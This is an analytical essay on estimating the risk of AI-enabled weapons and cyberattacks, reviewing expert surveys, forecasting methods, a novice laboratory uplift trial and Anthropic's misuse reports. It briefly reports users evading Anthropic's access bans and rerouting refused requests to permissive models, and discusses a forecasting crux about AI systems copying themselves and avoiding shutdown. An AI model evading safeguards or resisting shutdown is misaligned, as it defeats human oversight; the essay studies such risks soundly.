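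Forecasting tournaments offer a better test, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared models with people on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. AI has improved considerably since then, and the gap may have closed. But tournament questions resolve within months, so even a model that beat everyone on them might be poor at judging unprecedented attacks.

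For now, simulated experts are most useful where their errors would do little damage. An assessor can use them to find which factors most affect the overall estimate, then ask human experts about those factors. Simulated experts can also repeat an entire assessment within hours when a new AI system comes out, and a change in their answers is a reason to call the human panel back.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

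Saeri and colleagues' survey was much broader. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each person gave probabilities only for the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

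For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to describe what they expected within five years. Assuming nobody took new measures, they put an average of at least 10 points on "catastrophic" for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21.0, with a 95% interval of 15.1 to 27.5. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

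With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures undefined and acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different policies, so the result is harder to use than the biosecurity panel's 0.4%, which the panel estimated for a named set of safeguards.

If eighteen risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates this way, because they didn't ask for the combined probability, some of the risks overlap, and the risks are probably linked.

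### Why the two panels look so far apart

A constant risk of 0.3% a year amounts to 1.5% over five years. The 272-expert survey's 21% is about 14 times higher, so the length of the period explains almost none of the difference. The two studies also differed in these ways:

| | Biosecurity panel | 272-expert survey | Figure it probably raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | The biosecurity panel's for deaths, the survey's for the rest |
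| Cause | Any human-caused epidemic | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Mostly the survey's |
| Summary | Median | Mean | The survey's |
| Answer | One probability | 100 points over five levels | The survey's |
| People | Mainly biologists and biosecurity specialists | Specialists in AI risk | The survey's |
| Date | Before April 2025 | September to November 2025 | The survey's |

The money threshold may matter most. Cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, according to the estimate Anterola and colleagues use, or $2.5 trillion over five years. If AI caused 4% of that, the damage would reach the $100 billion threshold even without a major attack. Participants who added up ordinary fraud and ransomware could reasonably have put most of their points on "catastrophic", while those who pictured a single disaster would have put few there. Saeri and colleagues had already raised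 the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run, because some existing harms exceeded that amount.

The survey's category was also much wider, covering autonomous, chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as pathogens and malware. Its harms included the collapse of democracy. The biosecurity question was broader in that it set a lower threshold for deaths and counted an epidemic even if nobody had used AI to cause it.

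A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose that seven experts out of ten say 1% and three say 70%. The median is 1% and the mean is 21.7%, although nobody gave an answer near 21.7%. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophic outcomes, so their medians may be well below their means. They have published the data, so the medians can be calculated, which is the first step in comparing the two studies. Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on how the estimates are to be pooled, which is a separate question.

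The answer format can also push the number up. A participant with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly across the five levels, which puts 20% on "catastrophic". With a sixth level for even worse outcomes, that share would have been 17%. The participants weren't just spreading points evenly, although the panel's 21% is close to 20%. Their average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 out of 5, and an even spread gives 3. But even a weaker tendency to spread points evenly would matter for anyone whose real estimate was 1% or less.

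Specialists often give higher estimates than generalist forecasters for disasters that people cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030 at 1.22%, while superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The two groups were much closer on natural pathogens, where Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives medians of 0.85% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. So specialists aren't more pessimistic about every risk in their field. The type of panel can't explain the whole gap on engineered pathogens either, because the experts and superforecasters in the biosecurity study gave similar answers.

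Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, because the biosecurity panel answered before AI had matched the virologists and the larger survey took place afterwards. If the panel's conditional answer of 1.5% held in each of five years, the total would be 7.3%, and the survey's figure would be only three times as high. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the test, so people don't always adopt the estimate that they, or others like them, said they would.

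None of this shows which panel is closer to the truth. For the risk of a deliberate pandemic, the biosecurity panel's figure is the better starting point because it concerns one kind of event with one threshold, while the larger survey's 21% includes too many other things. The larger survey is more useful for identifying the broad areas that worry specialists, although its top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 for severity, too close together to rank with any confidence.

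### Asking about very small probabilities

How an assessor asks for a probability can matter more than any of these differences when the true answer is far below 1%. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that, in a survey accompanying the 2022 tournament, members of the public who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of the risk of human extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages.

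The commenter suggests that both formats bias people. A box marked "%" encourages people to enter a number between 1 and 99. The odds version included examples of rare events, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, which may have lowered people's answers. Experts with considered views and superforecasters who work with probabilities every day are probably less easily swayed, but it would be better for an assessor to test this by giving half the panel one format and half the other. If the two halves differ by a factor of ten, the panel's answer is uncertain by at least that much, even if the people within each half agree closely.

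Another forum comment, under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests asking for comparisons instead. Most people have no feel for a probability like 0.02%, but they may be able to judge whether an AI-assisted epidemic next year is more or less likely than some other rare event with a known frequency. A series of comparisons can narrow the estimate from both sides. The choice of events can still bias people, so the list should include events much more likely and much less likely than any answer the assessor expects.

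Splitting the event into steps also helps, because experts then estimate probabilities such as 20% or 60%, which they have more practice with. However, multiplying these estimates introduces errors of its own.

Careless answers distort the mean far more when most estimates are very small. Suppose that 99 people out of 100 believe the probability is 1 in 100,000, and the other misreads the question and answers 10%. The mean is then about 0.1%, or 100 times what almost everyone believes. The same mistake would hardly change the mean if the 99 had said 20%. Facilitators should therefore restate each very small or unusually large answer in another form and ask the person who gave it to confirm it: "You said 0.01% a year. That means you expect this about once in 10,000 years. Is that right?"

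The comment on low-probability forecasts also proposes giving more weight to people who handle small numbers well. Identifying them would take many questions. If someone gives 1,000 separate events a 0.1% chance each, about one should happen, but there is a 37% chance that none will even if the forecasts are perfect. If the true chances were ten times lower, there would be a 90% chance that none would happen. You therefore can't reliably tell from a record of 1,000 forecasts without an event whether the forecasts were accurate or ten times too high, and no expert on catastrophic misuse has a record nearly that long.

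## Changing an estimate when tests and incidents come in

Catastrophes are too rare for assessors to estimate their probability by counting them, so assessors have to revise their estimates using indirect evidence, such as test scores, experiments, reports of suspicious users and years without an attack. To decide how far to move an estimate, an assessor judges how probable the new evidence would be under each of two hypotheses and divides the first probability by the second. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the old odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

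Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, so the odds are 1 to 1. The model then passes a test that 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. This is weak evidence of danger, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 60%. Failing would have been fairly strong evidence of safety, since it would have multiplied the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and lowered the probability to 20%.

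Biology benchmarks used to provide that second kind of evidence. An organiser of a laboratory trial, who wrote about it for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says companies could help rule out some risks by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer use those results as reassurance, but the high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous.

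### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they usually reveal about real harm. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and judge how useful that help would be.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled trial | Whether people get further with AI than without it | Covers one kind of user, one set of tasks and models that soon become old |
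| 2 | Incident report | What real people tried, and how far they got | Intent is often unclear, and nobody knows how many cases went unseen |
| 3 | Expert red-teaming | Whether a model gives dangerous help to someone who knows how to ask | Experts notice mistakes that would defeat a novice |
| 4 | Benchmark | What a model can answer or solve on a screen | Involves no attacker and no equipment |
| 5 | Absence of attacks | That the yearly risk is not very high | Barely separates one small probability from another |

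This order applies to typical evidence. A well-documented attack that clearly depended on AI would count for more than any trial, and a sloppy trial deserves less weight than careful red-teaming. The trial organiser calls trials "first among equals" and warns against letting them replace other tests.

Benchmarks also vary in quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than two other common benchmarks, partly because it covers practical know-how that textbooks leave out. This is the troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) reported that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks,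 so an assessor should look at which questions a new model gets right, not just its total score.

Good results on computer-based tests may not carry over to a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight computer-based benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

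### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether chatbots help novices with physical laboratory work comes from a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

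The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the organisers used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

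The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To reliably tell 6.6% from a rate 1.4 times as high, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, about 20 times as many as this one had. (This calculation uses the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

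Measuring partial progress provides more data than counting only complete successes. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, which 69% completed with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted the steps in sequence, and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

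Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a planned result, but 1.4 is still the best single estimate of the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a similar range, 0.69 to 2.4, for the three core tasks together.

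The participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, red-teaming by experts will tend to overstate how much a model helps beginners.

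The trial was easier than a real attack in that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in that they set a deadline and banned participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What 77 forecasters expected

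Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These were the median answers:

| | Internet only | With AI | With AI ÷ internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters predicted best and virologists worst, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

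That ranking depends on what one wants to predict. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that AI multiplies success by only 1.3, which is close to the later estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates, but their medians imply a doubling. An assessor who needs the uplift could therefore rank the groups differently from one who needs the baseline. (The ratio of two medians may differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind, so this comparison is only rough.)

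### Working out the update

To measure how strongly the trial counts against each forecast, we can calculate the probability that exactly four of 77 people would succeed if the forecast were right. For a true success rate *p*, that probability is

1,353,275 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁷³

where 1,353,275 is the number of ways to choose four people from 77. The table compares several rates with 6.6%, the rate that would apply if AI had no effect and the group without AI had shown the true baseline.

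| True success rate with AI | Probability of exactly 4 in 77 | Evidence for "no effect" over this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 17.6% | 1 to 1 |
| 9.2% (1.4 times the baseline) | 8.3% | 2 to 1 |
| 16% (superforecasters' median) | 0.26% | 67 to 1 |
| 27% (median of all 77) | 0.00008% | 230,000 to 1 |

The result is overwhelming evidence against a 27% success rate, but it barely helps distinguish a modest uplift from none. Suppose an assessor had given a 50% probability to the 27% rate, 30% to the 1.4-fold uplift and 20% to no effect (invented numbers). After the trial, the probability of the 27% rate falls below one in 100,000, while the 1.4-fold uplift rises to 42% and no effect to 58%. The assessor should stop predicting a large effect, but has no good reason to conclude that AI didn't help at all.

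The table treats the 6.6% baseline as exact, even though it comes from only five successes. If each hypothesis uses the baseline that best fits both groups, the evidence against a 1.4-fold uplift drops from 2:1 to about 1.4:1. The evidence against a 2.25-fold uplift, the ratio between the forecasters' 27% and 12%, is only about 3:1. So the trial is much stronger evidence against the success rates the forecasters predicted than against their view of how much AI multiplies those rates. Someone who reads that "AI helped far less than experts expected" could miss this difference.

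### From novices' skill to the risk of an outbreak

Evidence should change only the parts of a risk model that it is about. This trial tested novices who had AI chatbots and followed known methods, so it is relevant to the steps where a lone amateur needs laboratory skill, but barely relevant to a state programme or to the number of people who want to attack. It also didn't test specialised biological design tools, which a bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks considers more important than chatbots for designing dangerous viruses.

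The forecasters reacted cautiously. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and forecast again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts too, so some may have followed the group.

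Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate outbreak risk if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did.

These three answers lie close to a straight line, with a fixed risk of about 0.2% that doesn't depend on novices, plus 0.02 percentage points for every 1% of novices who succeed. A fixed part makes sense because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people. It explains why five times the skill only roughly doubles the risk. On the same line, a 1.4-fold uplift would add about 0.05 percentage points. Whether AI has no effect or a modest one therefore matters little to this group's estimate of outbreaks, though it matters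 more to an assessor modelling amateurs alone.

Two of the forecasters' median risk estimates are hard to reconcile. Before the trial, their median forecasts were a 27% success rate for the AI group in 2025 and a 0.3% outbreak risk. When they were asked to assume a 25% success rate in 2026, their median risk estimate was 0.7%, although the assumed success rate was slightly lower than the one they had expected for 2025. The medians may come from different people, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent. But listing several possible results in one question may encourage people to give a different risk for each. A facilitator could test this by showing each half of the panel only one of the results.

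Writing down these conditional estimates in advance is still a good idea, because people who already know a result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. An assessor who has written "0.7% if the uplift is fivefold" has to move to 0.7% when that happens or explain why not.

### Results from old models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. According to the organiser's count for METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Active Site plans to repeat the study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

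The trial is much weaker evidence about those newer models. Suppose 2026 models either let 27% of novices succeed or have no effect. If they have no effect, we can assume the 2025 models had none either, and the trial had a 17.6% chance of producing four successes. If 2026 models let 27% succeed, the 2025 models might not have been good enough yet. If we give that a 50% chance (an invented number), the chance of four successes was about half of 17.6%, or 8.8%. So the evidence against a 27% success rate is only 2 to 1 for 2026 models, compared with 230,000 to 1 for the models in the trial. A larger trial in 2025 would hardly have helped, because most of the uncertainty is now about how much the models have changed.

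There is some direct evidence that models have changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the 2025 models, and found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make.

Some of the mistakes affected a planning choice that participants made on a computer before starting one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people actually used and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%.

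If better models had given all 60 people who reached this choice a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But it is a reason to doubt the forecasters' median prediction of only a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They had just learned that their forecasts for 2025 were far too high, and may have overcorrected.

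Evidence about hacking goes out of date in the same way. Testers often use a cyber range, a practice network that an AI system tries to break into. Anterola and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs on one range. That result alone would overturn an estimate that relied on earlier models failing such tests. With only ten runs, the true success rate on that network could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% is far from "almost never".

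A model's failures on a range go out of date sooner than its successes. A model that has completed an attack will still be able to do so next year unless the developer changes it or the safeguards around it. A failure shows nothing about the model's successor, and may not even hold for the same model once someone gives it better tools. An assessor who is reassured by a model's failure should state which model was tested and when the test will be repeated.

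Knowledge of who can carry out an attack also becomes outdated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the methods used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company's investigators had studied, including lone individuals. A 2025 estimate of the number of capable attackers is therefore probably too low. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

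More frequent trials would help check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker benchmark tests correctly, and the organiser proposes running them about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, and the organiser considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal suits models that a developer can still restrict after release. If someone has published a model's weights, a worrying result six months later comes too late for the developer to restrict access.

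A trial can also compare one model with another. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The task was AI research, so the figure can't be applied to biology. But a biology trial with the same design could show how outdated a 2025 laboratory result has become, without a group that has to avoid AI altogether. Such a trial would measure only the improvement over the older model, so an assessor would still need the 2025 result to estimate the total uplift.

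### Five suspicious cases in biology

Incident reports are about real users, but people can read the same report in opposite ways. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have either peaceful or harmful uses:

- a grant application, connected to a military research institute, for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous
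- plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals
- a grant application about viruses related to smallpox, which Claude drafted in about an hour
- a collection of venom toxins, with the stated aim of developing medicines
- the redesign of several toxins for a national research programme

All the users got around Anthropic's ban on access from their countries. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that institutions linked to hostile states want its models and routinely evade its controls. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

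Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article. Wain-Hobson argues in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do the work on the mosquito-borne virus today is to threaten or do harm, and he thinks the users' return after Anthropic banned them shows a hidden agenda.

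Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Wain-Hobson quotes in a later essay, thinks nobody can tell from the published facts whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions, their funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld most of this to protect people who may be innocent.

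Wain-Hobson complains that the experts in the *Science* article ignored the users' attempts to hide who they were. But scientists with peaceful aims would also have had to hide their location, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries. Suppose a project of this kind has a 2% chance of serving a weapons programme, and that all weapons researchers and 90% of other researchers who use Claude from such a country would conceal themselves. Learning about the concealment raises that chance only to 2.2%.

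Other details are more informative. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and proteins vague in official progress reports. If 60% of weapons researchers would do that, but only 20% of others, the probability that this is a weapons researcher rises from 2% to about 6%. (All these numbers are invented.) Andersen and Wain-Hobson might still disagree after this calculation, but they could then say whether they disagree about the 2%, the 60% or the 20%.

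Some other disagreements are about what AI contributed, not what the scientists wanted. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have done everything in the cases without AI, but that AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, since the company's safeguards had confined that user to its weakest models. So someone can believe a project was sinister and still think AI added little to it.

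Experts who agree on the facts can also differ over what to do. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have access to models with these abilities. Even a small chance that the work supports a weapons programme could justify that position.

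The cases should mainly change a risk model's estimates of who is seeking access and how well safeguards work. Anthropic reports that one operator returned within days of losing access, and that his platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. An assessor who had assumed that closing an account removes an attacker should considerably lower their estimate of how well that safeguard works. The cases provide very little evidence about the probability that anyone will release a pathogen.

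The number five also means little, because Anthropic selected the cases and can't count users it never noticed. In a separate search covering 30 days, it found about 35 research efforts linked to hostile states' institutions, most of which were ordinary civilian science. Press reactions add no more cases, however many experts comment. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons or will within two to three years. Their opinions may be well founded, but an assessor who has already counted the trials and incidents behind them likewise shouldn't count that evidence again.

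### Years without an attack

A long period without an attack is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Fifty years without one are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to about 6%, and most disagreements are about much smaller numbers. Such a record is about 21 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 6%, but only 1.6 times as likely as it is if the risk is 1%. Two experts who start with estimates of 0.1% and 1% should therefore still disagree widely after fifty years without an attack.

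The record is even less useful for judging the risk from AI, because in most of those years attackers had no capable AI to help them. The full record puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but only the most recent years are evidence about the risk with AI. If we count just two years, the 95% upper limit is 78% a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate.

It also matters why nothing happened. If nobody tried, the quiet years are evidence about attackers' motives but not about their chance of success, and AI could still make success likely for the first person who tries. If 20 groups tried and all failed, their chance of success per attempt was probably below about 14%, at the same confidence level. An assessor therefore learns more from counting failed attempts than from counting quiet years, though police and intelligence agencies may keep many of those attempts secret.

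## Finding out why experts disagree and combining their estimates

Suppose two experts have seen the same trials and incident reports, but one puts the risk of a catastrophic attack at 2% a year and the other at 0.02%. The average is about 1%, which neither of them believes. It is worth finding out what they disagree about before averaging, because some disagreements disappear once somebody identifies them. Five kinds are common:

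| They disagree about | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Each writes down the threshold, period and comparison they had in mind, then answers the other's version | The gap closes when both answer the same version |
| The facts | Both assume the same figure for a disputed quantity and estimate again | The gap narrows |
| The causal model | Each says how a particular finding would change their estimate | They move in opposite directions, or by very different amounts |
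| Background expectations | Both judge an unrelated case, such as how often long arguments about the future turn out right | They disagree there too |
| Values | Each gives a probability first, then says what they would do at several fixed probabilities | They would act differently at the same probability |

The two experts above might disagree partly about a fact. Say the first expects 20 attempts a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each, and the second expects two attempts with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If both assume ten attempts, their estimates become 1% and 0.1%. The first was 100 times the second and is now ten times it, so the number of attempts explained half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The other half is about how hard the attack is. (These numbers are invented.)

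Some factual disagreements are about what to count. Williams reports that some forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of bioweapons. Others would have included attempts, suspected attacks and cases in which somebody would have used a bioweapon if they could have got one. Most counted only events that met the question's threshold, which made the past frequency zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Forecasters can therefore accept the same history but start from different base rates. They can avoid this by first agreeing on a list of incidents to count.

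The same forecasters had different causal models. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but many doubted that anyone would want one, because pathogens are harder to aim than other weapons. Others had in mind groups that want to kill indiscriminately. News that a pathogen had become much easier to make should alarm these forecasters but barely change the estimates of those who doubted that anyone would want one.

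Values shouldn't affect a probability estimate, but they can. An expert who thinks a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm may round 0.3% up to 1%. Asking separately what the expert would do if the probability were 0.3% removes the reason to round up.

### An attempt to make two sides agree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued mostly about AI systems that escape human control, so their percentages aren't estimates of misuse risk, but the method would work for misuse too.

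The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change at least one side's estimate. The group came up with about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

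The two sides barely moved. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously that spring, not because of anything a skeptic had told them. Scientists who try this method often report mixed results too. In a survey covered in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said the collaboration had changed beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

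The strongest crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Here is what it would do to one typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
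| Estimate if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining the two chances in the last row gives about a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then 22% of 30.3 plus 78% of 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is only about one point, or 5%, less than today's. A yes would widen the gap. The crux narrows it on average only because Yael would worry less if nobody had found these abilities by 2030.

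A gap measured in percentage points mostly reflects the higher estimate. If the answer were yes, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold change that narrows the gap by less than one percentage point. Ratios are more informative for catastrophic misuse, where many estimates are below 1%.

A person's current estimate also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Skeptics who think that resolving a crux would probably win them over should therefore already have higher estimates.

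Cruxes about misuse could do better, because laboratory trials can answer some of the questions within months. Suppose Ana puts the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 2% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. The crux is whether a quarter of novices succeed in a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models:

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9 points |
| Estimate if a quarter succeed | 3% | 0.55% | 2.45 points |
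| Estimate if fewer succeed | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.45 points |
| Chance that a quarter succeed | 60% | 10% | |

By the same calculation, the expected gap falls from 1.9 points to about 1.0, so this trial would be well worth running. If the numbers had come out like Blake's and Yael's, the money might be better spent elsewhere. (Ana, Ben and their numbers are invented.)

### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could list most of the other's arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

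That omission matters because skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival. If five steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 3%, so listing five steps to extinction gives a risk of about 3%, while listing five steps to survival gives a risk of about 97%. Misuse estimates have a similar problem, because a single attack needs many steps to go right, which favours the skeptics' way of counting, but defenders have to stop every attack for decades, which favours the other.

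The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100. Its median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

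They also interpreted the same evidence differently. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four wouldn't change their estimate. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people could control it. Both groups were split, so agreeing on a growth forecast would have done little to resolve their disagreement about the risk.

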